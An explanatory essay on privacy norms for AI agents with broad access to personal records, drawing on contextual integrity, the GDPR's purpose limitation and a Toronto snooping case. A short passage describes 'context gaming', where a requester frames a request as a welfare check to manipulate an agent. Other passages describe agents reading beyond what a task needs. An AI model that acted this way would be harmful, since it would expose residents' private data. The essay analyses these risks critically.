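# Privacy norms for AI systems with broad access to personal data, and the limits of learning ethics from data

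## The problem of an assistant that can open every file

Privacy norms are the rules, some law and many only custom, about who may know what about whom. Organisations have begun to connect AI systems to mailboxes, personnel records and government databases. A system with this access has to decide which records to open for a task, what to do with the contents and whom to tell. Data protection law, computer security and ethics all bear on how it should make these decisions. Ethics also raises a question from machine learning about whether a computer can acquire ethical norms from records of what people say and do and, if so, whose norms it acquires.

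### What an AI agent is

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines as systems that independently pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Unlike a conventional AI tool, which returns an output for each request, an agent can plan a long series of steps and change the plan along the way.

An agent is built around a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next word better. They then adjust the weights again using examples of good responses to requests. After that, the model produces its own responses, people or other programs give each one a score, called a reward, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses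 more likely. Any tendency the model has to repeat or withhold a secret comes from this training and from its operator's instructions.

Engineers make an agent by putting a model in a loop and giving it tools, which are software functions that search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on such systems, describes this loop as one in which the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished the task.

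The records reach the model through retrieval, so they need not be in its weights. If they sit in a database, the agent translates the request into a database query and reads the rows that come back. For documents, software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the request in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the text the model is reading. Similarity in meaning is a crude filter. A search for a tenant's rent arrears can bring back a note about her depression because a caseworker once mentioned both in one paragraph. As Lahjouji and Colaco point out, a spreadsheet or text document seldom has access rules of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it.

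Most agents also keep a memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), separates short-term memory, which lasts for one cycle of work, from long-term memory, which carries over between sessions and may include a running profile of the user. The agent consults this memory as a separate store, like the mailbox, so writing to it does not retrain the model. Memory creates its own risk, because data an agent saves while serving one person can surface while it serves another. The AEPD also notes that the repositories an agent reads hold information about many people besides the user, as a mailbox does about everyone who wrote to it and everyone they wrote about.

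### Four acts behind one login

An agent often works with its user's or the organisation's credentials. These give it access, which here means only the technical ability to open a record. Permission to do something with that record is a separate matter, and there are at least four things an agent could do with it.

A housing clerk opens a tenant's file to look for a postal address. She uses the file when she prints the address on a letter. If she notices three missed appointments and a hospital letterhead, and concludes that the tenant is probably seriously ill, she has inferred something that no document in the file states. If she mentions it to a neighbour, she has disclosed it. She may have had every right to open the file and print the letter without having the right to tell the neighbour.

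The law distinguishes between some of these acts. In *CHAPTER I General provisions*, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines "processing" with a list of distinct operations that includes retrieval, consultation, use, combination and disclosure. The list does not include inference. The closest term is "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or economic situation. In Canada, the City of Toronto's (2026) breach protocol likewise names improper collection, use, disclosure and sharing as ways in which a breach can occur. According to Mondaq's *Ransomware encryption of personal information can be a privacy breach*, however, "use" in Canadian privacy law generally includes merely viewing a record, so an employee who opens a file out of curiosity and then closes it has already used it.

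The distinction between opening a record and using it still matters for an agent, because different safeguards apply to each. Access controls on a database prevent an agent from opening a record, but they don't limit what it does with a record it had good reason to open.

Inference is harder to guard against than the other acts, since the sensitive fact may not be recorded anywhere until someone works it out. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two ways answers can reveal such a fact. A single answer may let its reader deduce something it does not state. Or several answers, each within policy, may together reveal what none of them reveals alone, which the survey calls compositional leakage. For example, someone who has a list of flats that the city has fitted with grab rails and a list of who lives in which flat can work out which tenants are likely to be disabled.

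### Fourteen profiles in Toronto

Employees were using valid logins to look people up for private reasons long before anyone considered giving logins to language models. Dino (2026) sets out the findings from a recent Toronto case in *Privacy commissioner recommends safeguards after Toronto employee accessed 14 client profiles*.

In August 2024 Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) received a report that an employee of the city's social services division had been opening the files of acquaintances and of people suspected of receiving social assistance, and had told others in order to shame them. The city investigated and found 160 unauthorised look-ups of 14 people between April 4, 2023 and September 22, 2024, the last of them after the commissioner had received the report. The employee opened some profiles once and one 36 times. The people shared a surname, maiden name or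 address that the employee knew, or were connected to the employee's former spouse or children.

The employee could see pages containing birth dates, past addresses, income and assets, immigration status, caseworkers' notes and copies of identity documents. All 14 people received their services from the Region of Peel, a different authority, so the city concluded that the employee had no work-related reason to look at their records. The case-management system had evidently let a Toronto login open the records of Peel's clients anyway.

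The evidence that the employee opened files is strong, but the evidence that the employee disclosed their contents is much weaker. The city could not confirm that the employee had shared or printed anything. The commissioner still judged further disclosure likely because a member of the public had reported knowing about both the look-ups and the disclosure. The commissioner found a real risk of significant harm and recommended that the city notify everyone affected. The commissioner also found that the city gave no annual privacy training, required no annual confidentiality agreement from social services staff and did not audit their use of the system.

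Other Ontario cases follow the same pattern. In an earlier IPC decision, a Toronto police employee had searched a database for information about people for personal reasons and told a colleague the results. The police service itself acknowledged both the access and the disclosure in that case. Torkin Manes' *IPC Imposes Second Monetary Penalty Under Ontario’s Health Privacy Law* reports that in April 2026 the commissioner issued a $2,000 penalty after a clerk at a children's hospital inappropriately opened 436 patient records. IPC's *Privacy breach guidelines for public sector institutions* (2025) lists access by unauthorised people, including employees, first among common kinds of breach. These cases all came to light, and such records omit snooping that nobody reports.

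### What changes when the clerk is software

The AEPD advises organisations to begin by analysing an agent's task as they would if people did it. Its example is an agent that arranges an employee's business trip. An office assistant or outside travel agency would read the same diary and contact the same hotels, so the questions about purpose and necessity are the same. On this view, an agent that replaces the assistant and reads only what the assistant read adds no new use of data. It might even reduce the data used, for instance by keeping websites from tracking the employee's browsing.

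That is a sensible place to start, but it assumes that the agent reads only what the assistant read. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, warns in its report on agentic AI that organisations may define an agent's purposes very broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks, and may connect it to databases that those tasks do not need. This excess access matters more because agents work quickly and at scale. The Toronto employee took 17 months to make 160 look-ups, one profile at a time. An agent with the same login and a badly framed request could read every profile in the system within hours.

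Agents also combine information from separate systems. In a traditional city hall, the tax office cannot see the health visitor's notes, partly because of rules and partly because the two departments bought different software. That inconvenience has protected a good deal of privacy. An agent that queries both systems gives the model both sets of results together, and the combination may support conclusions that neither department could have drawn. The ICO lists the unintended inference of sensitive data among the risks of agentic AI, along with the concentration of personal information that a capable assistant tends to require.

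The combined data then spreads beyond the agent's answers. Lahjouji and Colaco emphasize that when a chatbot only answered questions, its operator needed to check only the answers. An agent also leaves personal data in the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the instructions it passes to tools and the notes it saves to memory, any of which an outsider or another program might read. It can give a discreet answer after sending someone's medical history to an outside translation service.

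The last change, a loss of human hesitation, is harder to define. A clerk who receives an odd request may stall, ask a colleague or ring the person back. No regulation creates that hesitation, and it guarantees little, since in Toronto the clerk was the one with the grudge. A language model has no former spouse, but it may well look one up for a user unless its training or the software around it prevents this. How much human hesitation remains depends on how the work is divided. The AEPD describes arrangements ranging from an agent that proposes actions for a person to carry out to one that acts while a person watches. People who only watch tend to accept what the system does without much scrutiny, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

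The one advantage of an agent is that an organisation can have it record every query it makes. The AEPD counts such logs as a protection because they allow audits and deter abuse. Toronto did not audit its employees' look-ups. But logs help only if someone reads them, and they also store personal data. If one language model serves many departments, its logs may contain details about the same resident from all of them.

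### The parties, and the file on Dana Reyes

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A city runs a records assistant, an AI agent that can read its residents' tax, housing, health-visit and complaint files. The assistant receives the message "Send me the file on Dana Reyes."

Dana is the data subject, the person the information is about. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The information need not be secret or embarrassing, or include her name if other details point to her. The European Union is revising the GDPR, and its member states had considered proposals to change this definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 they agreed to keep the current definition in their negotiating position, though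 the final text still had to be negotiated.

The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the city. The requester is whoever sent the message. The recipient is whoever would get the file. This is often the requester, but the requester can also ask the agent to send the file to another address. The GDPR's definition of a recipient leaves out public authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry under the law, but here the word includes them, because the agent has to decide whether to send them the file too.

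Data protection law adds two roles that concern responsibility. A controller determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The city is the controller of Dana's records. If it rents the assistant from a technology company that handles the records on its behalf, that company is a processor. The agent itself has neither role, and the AEPD treats it as a means that the controller has chosen. Similarly, Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the ICO's view that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

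The message might come from any of five people:

- Dana herself, who generally has a legal right to see what the city holds on her.
- The housing officer who handles her case.
- A former partner who is posing as Dana.
- A police officer who has no warrant.
- A researcher who is studying the city's services.

The wording is the same in each case, and the assistant's login opens the same records. The assistant would also have to assemble the "file" from four systems, and the complaints in it may name the neighbours who made them.

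## Contextual integrity: when it is appropriate for information to flow

Dana, her housing officer, her former partner, the police officer and the researcher would all receive the same records, but few people would want the assistant to treat all five alike. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that explains why. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced it to account for complaints about surveillance in public places. A street camera records only what any passer-by could see, so a theory that protects only private places and secret facts gives no grounds for objecting to it. Nissenbaum argued that every social setting, including the street, has its own norms about personal information, and that the camera violates the norms of the street.

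The 2004 article distinguished norms of appropriateness, which cover what information is fitting to reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which cover where that information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, merged the two into a single kind of norm about information flows.

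### The five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, holds that nobody can judge a flow without specifying five things about it:

- The sender, who passes the information on.
- The recipient, who gets it.
- The data subject, whom it is about.
- The type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a school grade.
- The transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows. Confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and the data subject's consent are all examples.

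The first three are roles, such as doctor, tenant or employer, and the same person can hold several. Suppose Dana tells a health visitor in confidence that she is depressed, which is an ordinary flow in health care. If the health visitor tells Dana's landlord, the recipient is wrong. If the health visitor sells the information to a drug company, both the recipient and the transmission principle are wrong. The street camera also changes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because people in a street can normally see whoever is looking at them.

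An information flow violates contextual integrity when it breaches a norm of its setting. Nissenbaum treats this as a prima facie violation, which stands unless closer examination justifies the new practice. The norms may be unwritten, and they vary between cultures. The setting depends on more than the place, so a doctor who asks a friend about her divorce in the hospital canteen is acting as a friend.

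### How it differs from secrecy and control

Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes two older definitions of privacy. Ruth Gavison defined it as a limitation of others' access to a person, which is close to secrecy. Charles Fried defined it as the control people have over information about themselves.

One case shows how the three views differ. Dana tells her doctor about a persistent cough. The doctor diagnoses tuberculosis and reports it to public health officials, as the law requires, although Dana asks her not to. An official then mentions it to Dana's employer. If privacy is secrecy, Dana loses privacy at every step, even when she talks to her own doctor. If privacy is control, she loses none by talking to her doctor, because she chose to, but she loses some when the doctor and the official each share her diagnosis without her consent. Under contextual integrity,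 only the remark to the employer violates her privacy, because doctors are supposed to report dangerous infections to health officials, and employers have no part in that arrangement.

Nissenbaum argues that treating privacy as secrecy sets it against nearly everything useful, since medicine, security and commerce all need information to move. She also objects to treating privacy as control, because this reduces it to a procedure in which any practice is acceptable once people have been notified and given a chance to refuse. In a passage from her 2010 book that Internet2 reproduces, she says the right to privacy is neither a right to control personal information nor a right to restrict access to it.

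*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk by Sophia Wushanley that defended the older view using almost the same medical example. Wushanley suggested accepting that privacy often does constrain the sharing of information, and that societies pursue other goods alongside it. On that account, Dana loses some privacy when the doctor makes the report, but the report may still be right. This matches Dana's likely feelings better than Nissenbaum's verdict does, but it helps a records assistant less, because the assistant would still need to know which losses of privacy are acceptable.

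### The norms in logical form

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) translated the norms into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. Its norms are either positive, permitting a flow if a condition holds, or negative, permitting a flow only if a condition holds.

Take a sender p₁, a recipient p₂, a data subject q and a type of information t. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∈ means "belongs to" and → means "if … then". A positive norm for Dana's city might let housing officers see the files of tenants assigned to them:

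inrole(p₁, city) ∧ inrole(p₂, housing officer) ∧ inrole(q, tenant) ∧ (t ∈ resident's file) ∧ assigned(p₂, q)

A negative norm might require a tenant's authorisation before a housing officer sees a health visitor's notes:

inrole(p₁, city) ∧ inrole(p₂, housing officer) ∧ inrole(q, tenant) ∧ (t ∈ health-visit notes) → earlier(authorised(q, p₂, t))

The four terms before the condition fix the sender, recipient, data subject and type of information, and the condition expresses the transmission principle. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, give the rule for combining such norms, where each φ⁺ is a positive norm, each φ⁻ is a negative norm and ∨ means "or":

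may send = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

So a flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. If Dana's officer asks for her rent ledger, the assistant may send it. The flow satisfies the positive norm, and it satisfies the negative norm because the "if" part is false when the document is not a health-visit note. If the officer asks for the health-visit notes and Dana has authorised nothing, the flow still satisfies the positive norm, since the notes are in her file, but it violates the negative norm, so the assistant may not send them. A general permission therefore cannot override a specific prohibition. If these are the only two norms in force, the assistant may not send the police officer anything, because no positive norm covers the police.

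DeYoung and colleagues extended the logic and used it to write out the disclosure rules of two American statutes, HIPAA for health information and GLBA for financial information. They estimated that organisations could enforce 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses with little or no auditing of individual disclosures. Many of the other clauses depend on facts that no database holds. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues cite a rule that lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. A computer can check who sent the message and when, but a person has to judge whether the hospital actually suspected one.

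The 2006 version also covered only the sending of information. An agent that reads Dana's health notes and quietly moves her down the waiting list for a flat has sent nothing to anyone. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) lists the use of data, and the purpose of that use, as matters that flow norms leave out. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded the theory might need a sixth parameter, for use. The next section covers the law's existing rule about purposes.

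### Five requests for one file

For Dana's file, the sender is always the city, acting through its assistant, and Dana is the main data subject. The other three parameters change with the requester. The verdicts below assume norms that many cities would recognise, and they would differ in a city with different norms.

| Requester | Recipient's actual role | Type of information | Transmission principle | Verdict |
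|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Data subject | Her own records, and the names of neighbours who complained | Her right of access, after proof of identity | Appropriate for her records; a breach for the names if the neighbours complained in confidence |
| Housing officer | Her caseworker | Housing, tax, health-visit and complaint records | Need for the case | Appropriate for housing records; a breach for health-visit notes and probably for tax records |
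| Former partner | Private person with no part in her dealings with the city | The whole file | Deception | Breach |
| Police officer | Law enforcement | The whole file | A bare request without a warrant | Breach |
| Researcher | Outsider to her case | A named resident's records | No consent or approval | Breach |

Small changes would reverse some of these verdicts. If a judge issued a warrant, it would be appropriate to send the police officer the records named in it. The researcher could probably have figures on repair times if the city removed every name first. The file also can't be judged as a whole. Dana's own request involves two flows, because both she and the neighbours are data subjects of the neighbours' complaints.

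If a former partner successfully impersonates the data subject, the assistant identifies the recipient as the data subject, and the flow appears to fit a norm. The actual flow is still inappropriate under contextual integrity, but the theory is limited in practice because it provides no way to verify who is typing.

### Testing a new practice

Existing norms do not cover everything a city might want to do with software. According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an information flow can conform to existing norms, breach one, or have no norm that applies to it, which they call a lacuna. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends, but in the other two cases someone has to evaluate the practice.

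Nissenbaum's evaluation starts with a presumption in favour of entrenched norms and then compares the old practice with the new one on three counts. Suppose the city wants its assistant to show housing officers the health visitors' notes, so that ill tenants get suitable flats sooner. The evaluator first considers the interests of the people affected. Tenants with asthma in damp flats would gain, but tenants whose notes mention heavy drinking might lose. The evaluator then considers ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, which matter here because the city would gain power over people who depend on it for housing.

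The last consideration is the purposes and values of the setting itself, which Nissenbaum thinks privacy debates usually neglect. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Tenants might likewise stop letting health visitors in, and the visitors would then have no reliable notes to share. It would be better to share less. The health visitor could tell the housing office that Dana needs a dry ground-floor flat without disclosing the diagnosis.

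### Whether the theory favours existing custom

A theory that begins with entrenched norms may protect bad ones, an objection Nissenbaum anticipated in 2004. According to a lecture summary (Radics 2009), *Privacy in Context* answers it by distinguishing what people actually do from what a norm prescribes, and by accepting a change to a norm if a challenger shows that the change better serves social, political and moral values. In 2019 Nissenbaum defended the presumption in favor of established norms, arguing that they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests. She conceded that critics might call this naive, since practices often become entrenched because they suit the powerful, but she hoped that the evaluation would expose such cases.

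Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, doubts that it would. Diamantis imagines neutral judges who apply the theory to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data. The judges must weigh freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and other values, which are not ranked. They must also decide what the setting is. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a library, whose users are doing research. Google could reply that its users are customers, or even the product it sells to advertisers. Companies can afford to argue such points for years, and any practice that survives becomes part of the custom judges use to assess the next one. When individuals win, their victories last only until a company brings the practice back in a modified form.

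Nissenbaum's reply answers the charge that the theory can never condemn a custom, because an evaluator can find that an old norm fails on all three counts, but it doesn't address Diamantis's question about who evaluates and with what resources. But Diamantis's argument is a prediction about courts that have not adopted the theory, and the article does not settle whether every rival would do worse. The worry about entrenchment seems well founded for the city. Once its assistant has searched four departments' records together for several years, combined searches will be the custom, and anyone who wants to separate the records again will have to argue against it.

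### Agents in many settings

Nissenbaum allows the designers of a narrow system to fix some parameters in advance. In hospital software, the data subject is nearly always a patient and the possible recipients are few. The city's assistant handles taxation, housing, health and complaints, sometimes within one request, so its designers can fix very little. It may even be unclear whether information has flowed. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider record a panel discussion, with Nissenbaum among the panellists, in which participants observed that agents complicate the ideas of sender and receiver. If the assistant is only a tool of the health department, no information flows when it reads Dana's notes, but if it also works for the housing office, the notes have arguably already left health care.

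Memory makes it easy for an AI system to carry information from one context into another. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot for health advice and later has it draft an email to a colleague. If the chatbot uses the medical details in drafting the email, it has moved them into a setting where other norms apply, even though the user supplied them willingly and may have switched the memory on. The paper recommends that systems record the constraints attached to information and not retrieve it merely because it is similar in meaning to the request.

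That remedy works only if the system can tell which setting it is in, and often it can't know this in advance. A request about a broken boiler may turn out to concern a neglected child, at which point different people have a claim to know. The theory offers limited help with borderline cases. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a progress report on modelling the theory for software, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019) found its notion of a norm difficult to define precisely. Their 2023 paper of the same title reported that how settings form, and what determines their purposes, still needed more work.

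People can also exploit uncertainty about the setting. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which organisations manipulate users' expectations so that a doubtful flow looks normal. A requester could do the same to an agent. The former partner might present the request for Dana's file as a welfare check, and an agent that infers the setting from the message would apply emergency norms.

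### Harm from a combination of flows

Information flows can also combine to cause a harm that none of them causes alone. KC and colleagues call this compositional privacy harm and give three conditions for it: each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have occurred if any step were missing, and the whole chain moves information out of its original setting in violation of that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

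Their main example is a cancer survivor who has the right under national law not to tell an insurer about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

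This example is harder for the law than for contextual integrity. KC and colleagues require only that each step be lawful, but a lawful step can still breach a norm. The chatbot breached one when it put details from a conversation about fear into an insurance form, so an evaluator examining that flow alone could have objected. The same is true of their everyday example, in which a friend breaks a confidence by repeating it at dinner and a guest then passes it on to an employer.

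The earlier case of the two lists, one of flats with grab rails and one of tenants, is harder. Each list may go to a building contractor for good reasons, and no norm forbids sharing either. Nissenbaum responds by treating an inferred fact as a type of information with its own norms. A fitness company may properly hold a customer's weight and step count, but that does not entitle it to information about the customer's heart inferred from them. She adds that the norms for the inferred fact may justify tighter limits on the data it came from.

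This reply correctly identifies the wrong but gives an agent no way to prevent it. To withhold the second list, the assistant would have to know that the contractor already had the first and foresee what the two would reveal together. It could check its log for lists it had sent, but it would have no record of lists the contractor got elsewhere. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, concludes that oversight of an agent must cover its whole sequence of actions and disclosures as well as its final output. Such oversight would catch combinations within one agent's work. But in the cases that KC and colleagues consider hard, no single company ever holds all the pieces, so nobody has the full sequence to inspect.

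### Whether language-model research applies the theory

Researchers who study language models have eagerly adopted contextual integrity, some to build the benchmarks discussed later. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of them apply it inadequately. They checked nine works against four tenets: that privacy is appropriate flow, that appropriate flows conform to norms, that all five parameters define a flow, and that the ethical evaluation tests whether the norms are legitimate. Only one satisfied the first tenet. The others measured something else under the same name, such as whether a model revealed sensitive facts, shared more than its task required, or broke a regulation. Many also used "context" to mean the details of one task, whereas in the theory it means a sphere of social life with its own roles and purposes.

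Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object especially to treating statutes as norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and privacy norms differ between communities in ways that statutes do not capture. Passing a test on HIPAA therefore shows that a model can apply HIPAA, but not that it understands privacy norms more broadly.

The researchers have a partial defence. A test needs correct answers to score against, and a statute supplies answers that people can check. Nissenbaum cites HIPAA and GLBA as evidence that privacy rules contain her five parameters, and she accepts simplification in carefully defined settings. Sharing only what the task needs is also a reasonable default for an agent that doesn't know the local norms. Apthorpe argued at the symposium that data minimisation and contextual integrity complement each other. An organisation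 can inflate its stated needs to satisfy the first or manipulate expectations to satisfy the second, he argued, and each test can catch what the other misses. No assistant can carry out an ethical evaluation of the purposes of public housing every time someone wants a file, but people can do so before the city switches the assistant on.

This is a better defense of the experiments than of the conclusions drawn from them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the existing work is not obsolete, and their complaint is strongest where a paper reports legal compliance or a count of leaked names as a measure of privacy. DeYoung and colleagues avoided that mistake in 2010 by explaining in a footnote that by "norm" they meant a clause of the law written as a formula, whether or not the clause captured an appropriate social norm.

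## Purpose limitation: using data only for what it was collected for

Purpose limitation, a rule in European data protection law, covers uses of data as well as disclosures, so it would apply if the assistant moved Dana down a waiting list because of her health-visit notes. Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Consulting a record counts as processing, so an assistant can break the rule by reading a record, before it starts writing its answer.

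Purpose limitation allows an organisation to use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. As Bruegger explains in *Purpose limitation*, the GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible in advance, provided the organisation applies appropriate safeguards.

The idea began with American worries about government computers. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a set of fair information practices. One was that people should be able to stop an organisation from reusing information about them for a new purpose without their consent. Congress put a weaker version into the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally requires a federal agency to get a person's written consent before disclosing a record, but makes an exception for a "routine use", meaning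 a disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. OECD guidelines in 1980 and a Council of Europe convention in 1981 brought the idea into international rules, and the EU adopted it in a 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced. The American compatibility test applies to disclosures, whereas the European one also covers an organisation's internal uses. This difference matters for Dana because her housing officer and her health visitor both work for the city.

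### Neighbouring rules

Purpose limitation is distinct from data minimisation, which Article 5(1)(c) defines as keeping data adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose makes necessary. If Dana's officer asks how much rent she owes and the assistant loads her whole file, the purpose is acceptable but the assistant has used more data than it needs. Conversely, a task may need only one sentence from the health notes and still be one for which the city should not use health notes.

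Confidentiality concerns who can access the data. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised access. The city could fully meet that duty while its own staff used Dana's notes for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for.

An organisation also needs one of the six legal bases for processing in Article 6(1), which include consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest and the organisation's "legitimate interests". Becker, in *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis*, places defining the purpose before choosing a basis. This order makes sense because nobody can judge whether processing is necessary for a public task without knowing what it is for. The legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* stresses that the compatibility test is not itself a ground for processing. A recital in the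 GDPR suggests that a compatible new use can rely on the legal basis for the original collection, but the original collection must have had one.

Purpose limitation alone would probably not stop the researcher who asks for Dana's file, because research counts as compatible with almost any original purpose. The city would still need a legal basis and safeguards, and minimisation would rule out sending a named tenant's file to someone who could work with anonymous figures.

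### The compatibility test applied to a damp flat

Suppose Dana's flat has mould. She wants the city, as her landlord, to repair it and refund some rent, but the housing office suspects that she caused the mould. Her housing officer asks the assistant for anything relevant to the dispute. The health visitor's notes record that Dana has asthma and depression, and that she dries laundry indoors with the windows shut. The officer would like to use the notes to decide her claim.

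Article 6(4) allows two exceptions to the compatibility test. Dana could consent to the new purpose (the next section discusses consent), or a law could authorise the use if it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of several listed objectives. Enforcing civil claims is on that list, so a legislature could in principle settle the question by statute. Otherwise, the city has to weigh at least five factors.

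It must look for a link between the old purpose and the new one. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-77/21* (2022), a Hungarian internet and television provider, Digi, had copied customers' data into a second database to run tests and correct errors. The court held that such a copy could be lawful if it passed the compatibility test, and it looked for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes. Correcting errors in a customer database helps the company serve those customers. The link is weaker in Dana's case. Mould harms people with asthma, so the notes and the dispute share a subject, but the health visitor wrote the notes to look after Dana, and the officer would use them to judge her claim against the city. The fact that the city is the controller of both sets of records doesn't strengthen the link.

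The context of collection also matters, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation. Dana let a health visitor into her home and talked about her depression. She would hardly have expected the notes to be read by her landlord, whom she depends on for housing.

Compatibility also depends on the nature of the data. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to health data, which makes compatibility harder to show for the asthma and the depression. The remark about laundry is less clear. It is not health data on its face, and the assistant could extract it without showing the officer the rest. But the officer would then lack context that might explain it, such as Dana keeping the windows shut because cold air sets off her asthma.

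Dana's diagnosis could strengthen the case for an urgent repair, but the laundry could cost her the refund. An officer who reads the notes to decide the claim will see both, and Dana can't know in advance which will matter more.

Safeguards can reduce the harm only slightly here. The GDPR mentions encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), but pseudonymisation is useless in a dispute with a named tenant. The city could let Dana see the extract and respond to it before the officer decides. That would make the decision fairer, but it wouldn't make the two purposes more closely related.

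The GDPR assigns no weights to these factors, so lawyers could disagree about the result. The use looks incompatible, mainly because of the confidential setting and what Dana stands to lose. Using the health visitor's recommendation only to move asthmatic tenants up the repairs list might be compatible, because the link between the purposes would be closer and the consequences mostly good. Under contextual integrity, the problem is the flow of the notes from health care to housing, whereas purpose limitation would apply even if the officer had received the notes properly, say to arrange an urgent repair, and later reopened them to fight the refund.

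### Changes to the rule in 2025 and 2026

The EU has not changed Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, but its planned revision of the law may. The revision is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states have agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own in February.

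A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the core rule word for word but changes the exception for archiving, research and statistics. Under the current text, these purposes shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. Under the draft, they are compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". In an April note, the Council presidency described this change as clarifying that research needs no additional compatibility test.

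That change is small by itself, but its effect depends on another amendment, which would define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time. The Commission's definition includes technological development and allows research to further a commercial interest. The June draft is stricter and requires autonomous, methodical work with verifiable results, though companies could still do it. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes a split in Parliament, where some amendments would confirm that developing and training AI can qualify and others would exclude it. If it does qualify, a company could train a model on data it already holds without assessing whether training is compatible with its reason for collecting the data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, therefore objects that the package weakens purpose limitation and lets commercial AI development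 use exceptions meant for public-interest science.

The member states also want a new article on AI, 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let organisations process personal data to develop or operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The article concerns the legal basis for processing, so it would not make every use compatible with the purpose the data was collected for. The June draft's recitals state that the GDPR's other requirements and principles would still apply. They also refer public authorities to the public-task basis, so the article would probably do little for a city's records assistant.

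Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already changed its rule on new purposes through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act added Article 8A to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, along with an annex of uses that organisations may treat as compatible. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* explains that an organisation needs to run the compatibility test only if its new use does not qualify in some other way, such as by appearing in the annex. The annex includes investigating crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. If a British police officer needed part of Dana's file to investigate a crime, purpose limitation would not stop the city from sending it, but the city would still need a legal basis and would have to send no more than necessary.

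### An agent without a single purpose

Purpose limitation is fairly easy to apply to a database that does one job. Someone who wants to use a repairs database for anything else usually has to ask. A general-purpose agent gets a new purpose with every instruction, and it chooses many of the steps itself. If an officer asks why Dana is behind on her rent, the assistant may search the health notes because illness is a plausible explanation, even though nobody at the city decided to use health data to explain rent arrears. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, warns that future agents may reuse information collected for a different purpose or seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge.

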